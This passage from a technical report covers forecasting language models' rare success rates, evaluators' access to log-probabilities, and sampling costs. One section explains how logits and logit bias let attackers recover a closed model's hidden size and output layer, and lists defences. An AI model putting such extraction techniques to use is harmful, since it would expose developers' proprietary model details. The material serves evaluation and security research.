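| HumanEval, code | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 0.05987 |
| HumanEval, code and text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 0.04402 |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 0.00352 |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | 0.003112 |

In the best-known result, the first row, the forecast from separate questions was off by only 0.05%. The same method was off by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19% in the other rows, so the accuracy in the first row was probably partly luck. That forecast also relied on log-probabilities. Hard questions had too few successes to fit a trend, so the researchers extrapolated the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate using a relation fitted to easier questions. The forecast from the average used only samples and was 9% too high. These are still good forecasts for such low success rates, but the largest model had only about 2.5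 times the training compute of the next largest.

Anyone reusing the method would also need to correct for a bias. If the true success rate is 10^-4 and sampling stops at the first success, after K samples, the estimate 1/K averages about 9 × 10^-4, because an occasional early success gives a very high estimate. If sampling stops at the second success, 2/K still averages about twice the true rate. Stopping at the r-th success and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias, but requires at least two successes.

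Some tasks did not follow the straight line. The researchers tested eight tasks in which a model had to infer an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, success rates rose increasingly faster than the line. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, so there were too few points to judge the trend.

The researchers proved that a task with several steps would bend the curve the other way, since the step that improves most slowly eventually limits progress. They suggest instead that a model may have several internal mechanisms for a task, with the best one determining the result. Suppose −ln p is 10/N^0.1 for one mechanism and 40/N^0.4 for another, with N measured in multiples of the smallest model. Up to N = 100, the first mechanism works better, and its trend predicts a success rate of 1.9% at N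 = 10,000. But the second overtakes it just after N = 100, and the true rate at N = 10,000 is 37%. Nobody could foresee this from the success rates of the smaller models. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because it is only that a curve with more parameters fits better.

### Forecasts from reference solutions

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues compared predictors with and without log-probabilities on the same models. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training, which covered about five orders of magnitude of compute. They chose 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH and sampled at least 16,384 answers to each problem from each copy, about 900 million answers in all.

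They fitted three laws, each with its own constants for every number of attempts k:

| Predictor | Formula for −ln(pass@k) |
|---|---|
| Compute C | E + A / C^α |
| Parameters N and training tokens D | E + A / N^β + B / D^γ |
| Average probability G of the reference solutions | E + A × (−ln G)^κ |

The constant E limits pass@k to exp(−E), however large the model. For a single attempt at GSM8K, the compute law gave an E of about 2, which would limit accuracy to about 14%. Krajewski and colleagues' models, whose training data included more mathematics, scored far higher with similar compute. The limit therefore comes from how the Pythia models were trained, not from the test. With 100 or more attempts, E was close to zero on GSM8K. On the harder MATH problems, E was still about 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which would limit pass@k to about 64%.

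Additional compute also helps more when the model gets more attempts. On GSM8K, α rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. A forecast of first-attempt accuracy may therefore greatly understate how quickly results improve with model size for a user who can try thousands of times.

To test the forecasts, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted each law only to models trained with less compute, then predicted the result of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model. The constants of the compute law and the parameters-and-tokens law became stable only when the fit included models whose compute was within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's. The constants of the reference-solution law were already stable in fits to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target.

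Yet all three laws predicted the target's pass rate about equally well. The reference-solution law was slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many. With enough large models in the fit, the compute law's error was about 10% of −ln(pass@k) for both one and 100 attempts. If the true pass rate is 5%, an error of that size gives a forecast of either 3.7% or 6.7%.

The stability may not extend to other tests. On MATH, the exponent κ of the reference-solution law was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, while the compute law's exponent was stable over three. The reference-solution law also requires the larger model's value of G, which a forecaster has to predict from compute before that model exists. This adds another source of error. Once the model exists, the law can estimate its pass rate with little compute and no sampling.

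It also matters how G is calculated. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues describe it as an average log-likelihood, but their formula averages the probabilities themselves:

G = [P(solution 1 | problem 1) + … + P(solution n | problem n)] / n

The problems with the most probable solutions therefore dominate G. Suppose one of 128 solutions has a probability of 10^-10 and the others have 10^-40. If a better model raises the other 127 to 10^-20, G hardly changes, although the average log-probability rises by about 46 nats. Easy problems also dominate the pass rate when most problems are nearly impossible, which may be one reason G predicts it well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues say they don't know why the probability of one particular solution tracks the pass rate so closely, even though each problem probably has very many valid solutions.

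They also showed mathematically that the second law reduces to the first, with α = βγ/(β + γ), if a developer always divides compute optimally between parameters and training tokens. With a different division, a model performs worse than the first law predicts. For example, if β and γ are both 0.4, a model with four times the optimal number of parameters for its compute performs like an optimally divided model trained with about half the compute. A forecast based on compute alone can therefore fail if the small and large models have different ratios of tokens to parameters.

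### Probability on the wrong options

In multiple-choice tests, a larger model can assign more probability to the right option than a smaller model does and still get wrong a question that the smaller model got right, because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow. The table shows an example with two options.

| Model | P(right option) | P(wrong option) | Right option's share | Result |
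|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.010 | 0.005 | 67% | Correct |
| Larger | 0.040 | 0.060 | 40% | Wrong |

A forecaster who had predicted the fourfold rise in the right option's probability would probably have expected a better score.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compared how strongly different scores correlate with training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The correlations were calculated for each question across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the right option. That share fell to about 40% when the score was the right option's probability divided by the total for all available options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations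 further.

The Brier score did not restore them, although it had removed some jumps in the LaMDA results. A score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict, because it depends on probabilities that nobody has forecast.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may reverse the result on one question and leave another unchanged, and these changes need not cancel out. The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute increases, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting every wrong option on every question separately, but they did not test whether this works.

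Written answers avoid this particular problem, since the success rate does not depend on which wrong answer is most likely. This is a good reason to forecast success rates on written tasks, even though measuring those rates takes far more resources.

### How often the trends hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. In 18 of them (39%), task performance had a close straight-line relation to a transformed measure of loss on ordinary text. In the other 28, as the loss improved, performance fell, changed direction, varied too much to fit, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

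Seemingly minor choices also changed the results. Among models with the same loss, those trained on one collection of web text appeared better at CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than those trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on program code instead of web text. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used different model designs and a different number of answer options.

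The 39% figure is good evidence that a forecaster cannot assume a regular trend. It is weaker evidence against the two-step method, because Lourie and colleagues used the loss on general text rather than the log-probability of the correct answers. An S-curve might also fit some of the tasks where performance rose suddenly. All 46 tasks came from one earlier study, so the share could be quite different for other models and tests.

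A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions in MMLU into ten groups by how well smaller models did on them, then compared performance across 56 models of increasing compute. Performance on the hardest questions first fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. These changes largely cancelled out until both groups began to improve, at about the point where overall accuracy started to rise sharply. Five tests from BIG-bench showed similar patterns to varying degrees.

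One hard question is about where heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right option an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the option that would have been right without "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses.

Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. The smallest models give all four options similar probabilities, while slightly larger ones make more confident guesses. If questions count as hard because those guesses were wrong, performance on the hard group will seem to fall at first even if the models have learned nothing.

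Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast larger models' accuracy. They divided the questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, using only models below the size at which accuracy began to rise sharply. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU and two BIG-bench tests, this predicted the later rise better than a single S-curve. However, they identified that size from the larger models' results and chose the shapes of the curves to match the patterns they had seen, which a developer could not do before training a larger model.

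### Direct fits and learned predictors

In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple argued that forecasters should skip the log-probability step. They first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, then fitted the rescaled accuracy Q directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at a fixed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted each method to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the results of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

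| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct law with one bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, with a straight line in the second | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, with an S-curve in the second | 4.7 | 6.4% |

In another table in the same paper, the direct power law has an average error of 2.0 points, still less than half that of either two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second. Accuracy correlated strongly with log-probability in their models, so the choice of intermediate measure was probably not the cause.

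These results favour direct fits when the smaller models already have some success. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the power law only to results at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. An evaluator whose models all score near zero would have nothing to fit, and would still need log-probabilities or very large numbers of samples. The average prediction error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, and 5.6 points on GSM8K.

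A different objection, from *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), is that the S-curve fitted in the two-step method can depend on the starting values given to the fitting program. The paper replaces the two steps with an item response model, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make the forecast, using 144 training runs of small language models and their scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the language model assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts accuracy over the rest of the run.

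The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to the average loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves an unfair advantage by supplying the true future loss. The S-curves' errors were about four times as large on model families that were not in the training data as on new runs of familiar models. On MMLU, the S-curves were barely better than always predicting the average accuracy from the training data.

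On eight of the ten main tests, a version of the network that received only past accuracies made smaller errors than one that also received average probabilities. The full version, which received each token's probability separately, did better than both. This is good evidence that averaging discards useful information. But Hu and colleagues mostly predicted later results in a run that had already begun, which is easier than predicting a much larger model's results from scratch.

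Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also looked at individual tokens, but in expert solutions to the test questions. At each token, they recorded measures such as whether the expert's token was the model's top prediction and how uncertain the model's predictions were. By giving extra weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones, they obtained 80 scores from one pass through each solution. They used such scores to predict accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of forecasts from loss or compute.

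They also combined the scores to rank 18 reasoning models on tests that were not used to choose the combination. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for a method based on the weighted log-probability of the expert solutions. Choosing the most informative tokens seems to matter more than adding up the probability of the whole solution. However, a ranking does not show how often any of the models will succeed.

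### Checking a forecast

A forecaster should test the method by setting aside the largest available models, predicting their results from the smaller ones, and comparing the predictions with the actual results. The compute gap between the two groups should be at least as large as the gap in the real forecast. A test over a factor of 2.5, as in the PassUntil experiments, provides little evidence about a forecast over a factor of 1,000. Testing on larger models is necessary even when a law fits the small models closely. In Krajewski and colleagues' experiments, the direct law with a bend fitted the smaller models more closely than the plain power law but predicted the larger ones less accurately.

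The forecaster should choose the formula, the questions and the prompt format before looking at the largest models' results. Plotting each question separately can show whether some are getting worse while others improve. For multiple-choice tests, the forecaster should also plot the probabilities of the wrong options.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into the one that is released, can also break a trend. Refusal training can make a correct answer much less likely, while reinforcement learning can make it much more likely. If the small models are base models but the large one will be post-trained, the trend at best predicts the success rate of the large base model rather than the version people will use. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their laws only to models without post-training and warn that later training may require different formulas. A developer can reduce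 the problem by giving the small models the same post-training. But a small model that rarely succeeds may gain little from reinforcement learning while a larger one gains a lot, so the forecaster should also check whether the benefit of post-training grows with model size.

A forecast should also include an interval. One way to estimate it is to refit the formula on many random samples of the questions and small models and record how much the forecast changes. This captures noise in the data but not the error from choosing a wrong formula, so the forecaster should also compare the forecasts from formulas that fit about equally well. If training the same model twice can give very different results, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the interval should include that variation too.

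Few of these studies report intervals, and Krajewski and colleagues list their absence as a limitation. Hu and colleagues' network does produce intervals, and its 80% intervals were only slightly too narrow, containing the true accuracy 77.6% of the time. For a dangerous ability, the upper end of the interval matters more than the central forecast. In the worked example, a developer who had trained only the two smallest models would have to prepare for an accuracy of at least 87%, since nothing in the data would favour 69%.

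## What model interfaces return and why log-probabilities are withheld

Most of the measurements described so far require the probability that a model assigns to a text the evaluator chose. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can calculate this probability. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so outsiders see only what the developer's interface (API) returns. For many leading closed models, the API no longer returns log-probabilities.

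### Four levels of exposure

| What the interface returns | What an evaluator can learn about a known answer |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities for any supplied text | Its exact probability, in one request |
| Log-probabilities of generated tokens and a short list of likely alternatives | The exact probability of each answer token on the list, and an upper limit for the others |
| Log-probabilities of generated tokens only | Its exact probability if the model happens to write it, and otherwise an upper limit |
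| Text only | How often it appears in samples |

Suppose the correct answer is a single token and the model has given 100 wrong answers. If the evaluator sees only text, the success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the interface also returns the log-probability of each generated token, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the different wrong tokens. If four wrong tokens appeared and their probabilities total 99.95%, the correct token has a probability of at most 0.05%, which is 60 times lower than the limit from text alone.

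A list of the 20 most likely tokens is more useful. If the correct token is on the list, one request gives its exact probability, however small. If the correct token is missing, the evaluator knows only that it is less likely than the twentieth. When the twentieth token has a probability of 10^-5, the correct token's probability could be 9 × 10^-6 or 10^-15.

For longer answers, the lists only cover the text the model writes. If its first token is wrong, the later lists give probabilities for continuing a different answer. Letting the evaluator supply the beginning of the reply mostly removes this limitation. In the ten-token example from the start of this report, each correct token has a probability of 0.25 given the ones before it. At most four tokens can have a probability that high, so the correct token is always among the top 20. The evaluator could make ten requests, supplying one more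 answer token each time, and add up the ten values to get the full score of −13.86. If any of the ten tokens were missing from its list, the evaluator could only calculate an upper limit on the full score.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested open-weight models by scoring supplied text, which the interfaces to closed models could not do. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers instead asked whether the context supported a proposed choice and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. They describe this as a weaker substitute. It measures whether the model endorses a choice, which can differ from how likely the model is to make it. The other closed interfaces they tried either rejected the request or returned no usable log-probabilities.

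### How access narrowed

OpenAI's early interfaces continued whatever text the user supplied. An option called echo returned the prompt along with the continuation, and if log-probabilities were also switched on, the interface returned them for the prompt's tokens too. Anyone could therefore use forced scoring on OpenAI's models by putting a question and its reference solution in the prompt. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that in 2023 OpenAI stopped users from combining the two options, though each still worked alone.

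Some later chat models still returned log-probabilities for the text they wrote. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as returning up to 20 alternatives per token. The reasoning model o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) returned none. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports, in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, that a non-reasoning GPT-5 chat variant also returned none. If that is right, reasoning does not fully explain why log-probabilities were withheld.

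Google introduced log-probabilities later and then withdrew them from newer models. In an early thread on its developer forum, *Get logprobs at output token level*, one user hit a daily limit after three requests. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's Vertex AI cloud platform would return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned log-probabilities until the interface began rejecting the requests. This may explain why Hsiao gives the cut-off as Gemini 3.0 Pro in one place and 3.1 Pro in another.

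### What was available in late 2026

OpenAI has the clearest documentation on log-probabilities. Its guide *Using GPT-6*, current in late November 2026, tells developers to remove all log-probability settings from their requests unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they cannot return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. The guide implies that these three return log-probabilities when reasoning is off, but does not confirm it, and it covers no model later than GPT-6.1. The API reference offers log-probabilities only "with assistant messages", which means text the model has written.

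The same guide tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings when a model reasons. Evaluators who fall back on sampling therefore can't choose these settings, and the success rate they measure applies only to OpenAI's settings.

User reports about the GPT-5 series fit this policy. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned log-probabilities for generated tokens, but according to an error message they quote, reasoning models do not support them. Hsiao's experiments used log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which confirms part of this. It is less clear how many alternative tokens these two models can return. Hsiao gives a maximum of five for both. Users found that requesting two or more caused server errors on both, but one user later requested 20 from GPT-5.4 successfully. These errors look more like a fault than a policy,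 so an evaluator should test the exact model and settings before planning a study that depends on log-probabilities.

The best evidence about Google's models is a forum reply. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug and was told in reply that the interface was working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them for J_Kvt. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer Interactions interface also lacks the settings for requesting them. Hsiao, a researcher outside Anthropic, reports in a survey that no Claude model has ever returned log-probabilities.

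Open-weight models are easier to measure, even on someone else's servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) obtained log-probabilities from hosted Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models, and from every xAI model available at the time. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports a documented limit of 20 alternative tokens for DeepSeek's own interface and for GLM models hosted by Cloudflare, but warns that some interfaces for reasoning models may restrict the option. It gives the same limit for Gemini, but newer Gemini models return no log-probabilities, so a documented setting does not guarantee that a particular model supports it.

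| Model | Log-probabilities returned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Official guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None when reasoning, probably generated tokens otherwise | Official guide, partly by implication |
| Gemini 3 series | None | Survey and forum reply |
| Claude | None | Survey |
| Open-weight models on commercial hosts | Generated tokens, often with up to 20 alternatives | Researchers' tests and reviews of documentation |
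| Open-weight models on the evaluator's computers | Any supplied text | Follows from having the weights |

### What log-probabilities reveal about a model

Developers of closed models usually keep their size and design secret. In March 2024, two research groups showed that log-probabilities can reveal some of this information. This is possible because the output layer computes one logit for each token in the vocabulary from a much shorter hidden state, so the logits cannot vary independently. In the Llama models that Carlini and colleagues cite, the hidden state has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

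Someone who sees a model's logits for enough prompts can work out its hidden size, which is how many numbers its hidden state contains. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the output layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit always equals the sum of the first two, and an observer who noticed this pattern could infer that the hidden state has only two numbers. In a real model, once the observer has collected more sets of logits than the hidden state has numbers, every further set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The point at which this begins reveals the hidden size. The observer can also recover the output layer from the same data, up to an unknown linear transformation.

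Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on six open models, and the estimated hidden size was within one of the true value for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model in effect used only 757 dimensions. They also recovered the output layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

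The hidden size is commercially useful to know because it tends to increase with the total number of parameters. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's output layer, and no obvious way to extend the method to other layers. They left open whether the method is a greater threat than distillation, in which a competitor trains a model to imitate another's outputs. Log-probabilities can help with distillation too, because a list of 20 token probabilities gives the competitor more information about how likely the model is to produce each alternative than a single sampled token does.

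Log-probabilities may also expose what the model was given to read. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cites earlier work that used them to reconstruct a prompt from the model's output, which could reveal a developer's confidential instructions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on top-20 lists needed as few as 100 examples to predict some attributes better than chance. It warns that the top logits can leak information people would reasonably expect to stay hidden.

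Outsiders can also use log-probabilities to hold developers to account. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses them to detect when a provider has changed the model or software behind an interface. An evaluator could check this way whether the model on sale is still the one that passed the tests.

### Defences, and whether they explain the withdrawal

The attack on OpenAI's models relied on another feature, logit bias, which lets a user add a chosen amount to a token's logit. Adding 10 multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000, so a token with a probability of 10^-6 rises to about 2.2% and may enter the list of top alternatives. The user can then correct for the bias to find the original probability. This let evaluators measure the probabilities of tokens missing from the list, but it also let an attacker reconstruct the logits of the whole vocabulary.

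OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues privately reported the problem. The researchers do not specify each change, but they discuss several possible defences:

- Removing logit bias, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, would stop their attack and also end some legitimate uses.
- Refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive.
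- Adding random noise to the logits could prevent the attack but might make the model less useful.
- Adding extra dimensions to the output layer would make the model look larger than it is.

Only some of these defenses would seriously affect forced scoring. If a developer added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each token's log-probability, the noise in the total for a ten-token answer would have a standard deviation of about 0.32. The estimated probability would then typically be off by a factor of about 1.4, which hardly matters for telling a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. It is unclear whether so little noise would protect the model, because Carlini and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments.

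This leak probably does not explain most of the later restrictions. OpenAI stopped scoring prompts before the two papers appeared, and afterward it still returned top-20 lists for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google introduced the feature on Vertex AI more than a year after the attack became public, then withdrew it from Gemini 3. Since OpenAI's restrictions apply mostly when models use reasoning, it may also want to protect its models' hidden reasoning traces or make them harder to imitate. OpenAI's guide and the reply about Gemini 3 give no reason, so any explanation is partly a guess.

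### Rules and proposals on evaluators' access

A developer can withhold log-probabilities from the public and still give them to selected evaluators. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. As Charnock and colleagues explain, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but the Code does not settle what each would involve. They propose three access levels to match:

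| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text and reasoning traces, including from versions without safety training | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, fine-tuning and control over sampling | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also all logits, activations and gradients | Step changes in capability, or when a release depends on the results | More innovative |

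The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently. They count log-probabilities as state of the art partly because OpenAI offered them in 2023. That is a strong argument that such access is feasible, since any paying customer once had it. But the public interface has since become more restrictive, so evaluators may now have to negotiate for access they used to get automatically.

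AL2 also may not be enough for forced scoring. Charnock and colleagues define log-probability access as seeing the log-probabilities of output tokens. An interface could meet that definition without letting the evaluator score a reference solution. The evaluator would then learn the exact probability of each wrong answer the model wrote, but perhaps nothing about the right one. Full access to logits would solve the problem but comes only with AL3. An evaluator who wants to measure rare successes should therefore ask explicitly for the ability to score supplied text.

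According to Charnock and colleagues, one of the minimum conditions for external evaluations in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator who needs to know whether a success rate is 10^-4 or 10^-8 could argue that text alone is insufficient, since sampling at those rates may be impractical. But the standard does not state which kind of access each type of test requires, so the developer could disagree. The Forum is more specific about fine-tuning, recommending that evaluators be able to fine-tune the model whenever customers can.

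Short test periods are another reason to ask for log-probabilities. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Log-probabilities can partly make up for the shorter time because with them evaluators need fewer samples to reach the same precision.

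### Security and staffing objections

The security objection is that evaluators could leak or misuse what they learn. Charnock and colleagues cite the 2024 attack as an example of how log-probabilities could reveal a model's design. They also warn that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusal training to plan a cyberattack. The last risk would exist even if the interface returned only text, because it comes from access to the unrestricted model. The fine-tuning included in AL2 is riskier than log-probabilities because it can remove a model's safeguards. A developer who objects to fine-tuning could still provide log-probabilities.

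Ordinary forced scoring also reveals far less than the attack needs. To find a hidden size of 4,096, an attacker needs values for more than 4,096 tokens after each of more than 4,096 prompts, or about 17 million values. An evaluator who scores 1,000 reference solutions of ten tokens each receives 10,000 values, or 1,000 if the developer returns only the total for each solution. A dishonest evaluator could try to collect more, but the developer can limit the number of requests and inspect them. Carlini and colleagues point out that such limits are hard to enforce on the public, because an attacker can open many accounts and the developer would have to track everyone's requests. Neither problem is serious when there are only a few evaluators and the developer knows who they are.

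Charnock and colleagues suggest further safeguards from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and records of who did what. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. This conclusion is convincing for log-probabilities alone but less certain for AL2 as a whole, because they rely on public information and comparisons with other industries, and did not test the safeguards on a frontier model.

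The staffing objection is that developers may have few people with the experience to set up and supervise this access, and those people may be busy, especially since the work often comes just before a release. Charnock and colleagues reply that shared standards would reduce the time spent negotiating each evaluation, and that a dedicated contact person could coordinate the work. Log-probabilities should also need less preparation than most other kinds of deeper access, because the model already computes them whenever it generates text. The developer would mainly have to build and maintain a restricted interface, or run the scoring program for the evaluator.

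But if the developer runs the program, it sees the evaluator's questions and reference solutions and could train later models on them. The evaluator would also have to trust the scores the developer reports. One proposed remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which neither side sees the other's confidential material. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

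## What evaluators lose without log-probabilities and what can replace them

An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate a model's success rate by counting successes. If each sample succeeds with a small probability p, n samples yield np successes on average, and the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 20% therefore requires about 25 successes, or 25/p samples, which is 250,000 samples when p is 10^-4.

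### The cost of counting successes

The cost depends mostly on the length of each attempt. The first two rows of the table use round, illustrative prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, since actual prices vary widely. The prompt has 100 tokens and the answer has 10. The last two rows use measured costs from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cyberattack tasks, paid an average of $3.81 per run on a challenge about misused cryptography and $40.18 per run on one that involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw.

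| Task | p = 10^-2 (2,500 samples) | p = 10^-4 (250,000 samples) | p = 10^-6 (25 million samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | $0.75 | $75 | $7,500 |
| Short answer after 5,000 tokens of reasoning | $126 | $12,600 | $1.3 million |
| Agent run at $3.81 | $9,500 | $950,000 | $95 million |
| Agent run at $40.18 | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |

Forced scoring of the short answer processes the same 110 tokens once and costs about $0.0002, whatever the success rate. At a success rate of 10^-4, sampling uses 27.5 million tokens and gives a less precise result. A test of 1,000 such questions would cost $75,000 by sampling and about $0.22 by scoring.

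Scoring saves much less on the other tasks. With a reasoning model, the evaluator still has to sample traces, and for an agent, the lower bound from a reference solution is usually far too low to be useful. Evaluators also lose little without log-probabilities when they test open-ended requests, which have too many correct answers to list, or abilities with success rates of a few percent, which a few hundred samples can measure. So log-probabilities are most valuable for large sets of questions with short, definite answers.

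Evaluators can use fewer samples by splitting a task into milestones, or by stopping after one or two successes as PassUntil does, but both methods have the biases described earlier.

An attacker needs only one success, which costs on average the price per run divided by the success rate p. Irregular calls this the expected cost per success and argues that evaluators should report it. Even at success rates of 1.7% and 4.16%, a success on the two challenges cost only $224 and $965 on average. Measuring the success rate to within 20% costs 25 times as much as one success, so an evaluator may have to spend far more than the attacker.

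An evaluator who has spent a sum S on runs that all failed can conclude from the 3/n bound, with 95% confidence, that a success costs at least about S/3 on average, whatever the price per run. After $10,000 of failures, the average cost of a success is at least about $3,300, provided that the attacker pays the same prices and uses the model no better than the evaluator did. Both conditions are doubtful because, as Irregular points out, prices may fall tenfold in a year and attackers may have better tools.

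### Extrapolating pass@k from a few samples

If a test contains many problems of varying difficulty, the evaluator can use the easier ones to estimate how many of the harder ones the model would solve with more attempts. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to log pass@k against log k. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method often predicted pass rates above 100%.

They identify several causes. The estimates of pass@k for different k come from the same samples and vary in precision, but ordinary regression assumes independent, equally precise data. The early trend may also differ from the later one. For example, suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten, mostly because of the first term. A power law through these two points predicts 0.5% at 1,000 attempts. The true share is 5.1%, about ten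 times as high, because the second term shrinks much more slowly.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model how success rates vary between problems. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For any α and β, they can calculate how likely the observed numbers of successes and failures would be, and they choose the values that make the data most likely. This is called a beta-binomial fit. The forecast is then

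pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. For large k, the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−α), so the forecast depends heavily on how many problems have success rates close to zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the average success rate is one third, and 2.8% of problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, the average is also one third, but 12.3% remain unsolved.

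Because the hardest problems matter most, the method gives them more samples. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. In simulations, this helped most when there were a few very hard problems and many easy ones. It made little difference when most problems were hard, since there were few easy problems to take samples from.

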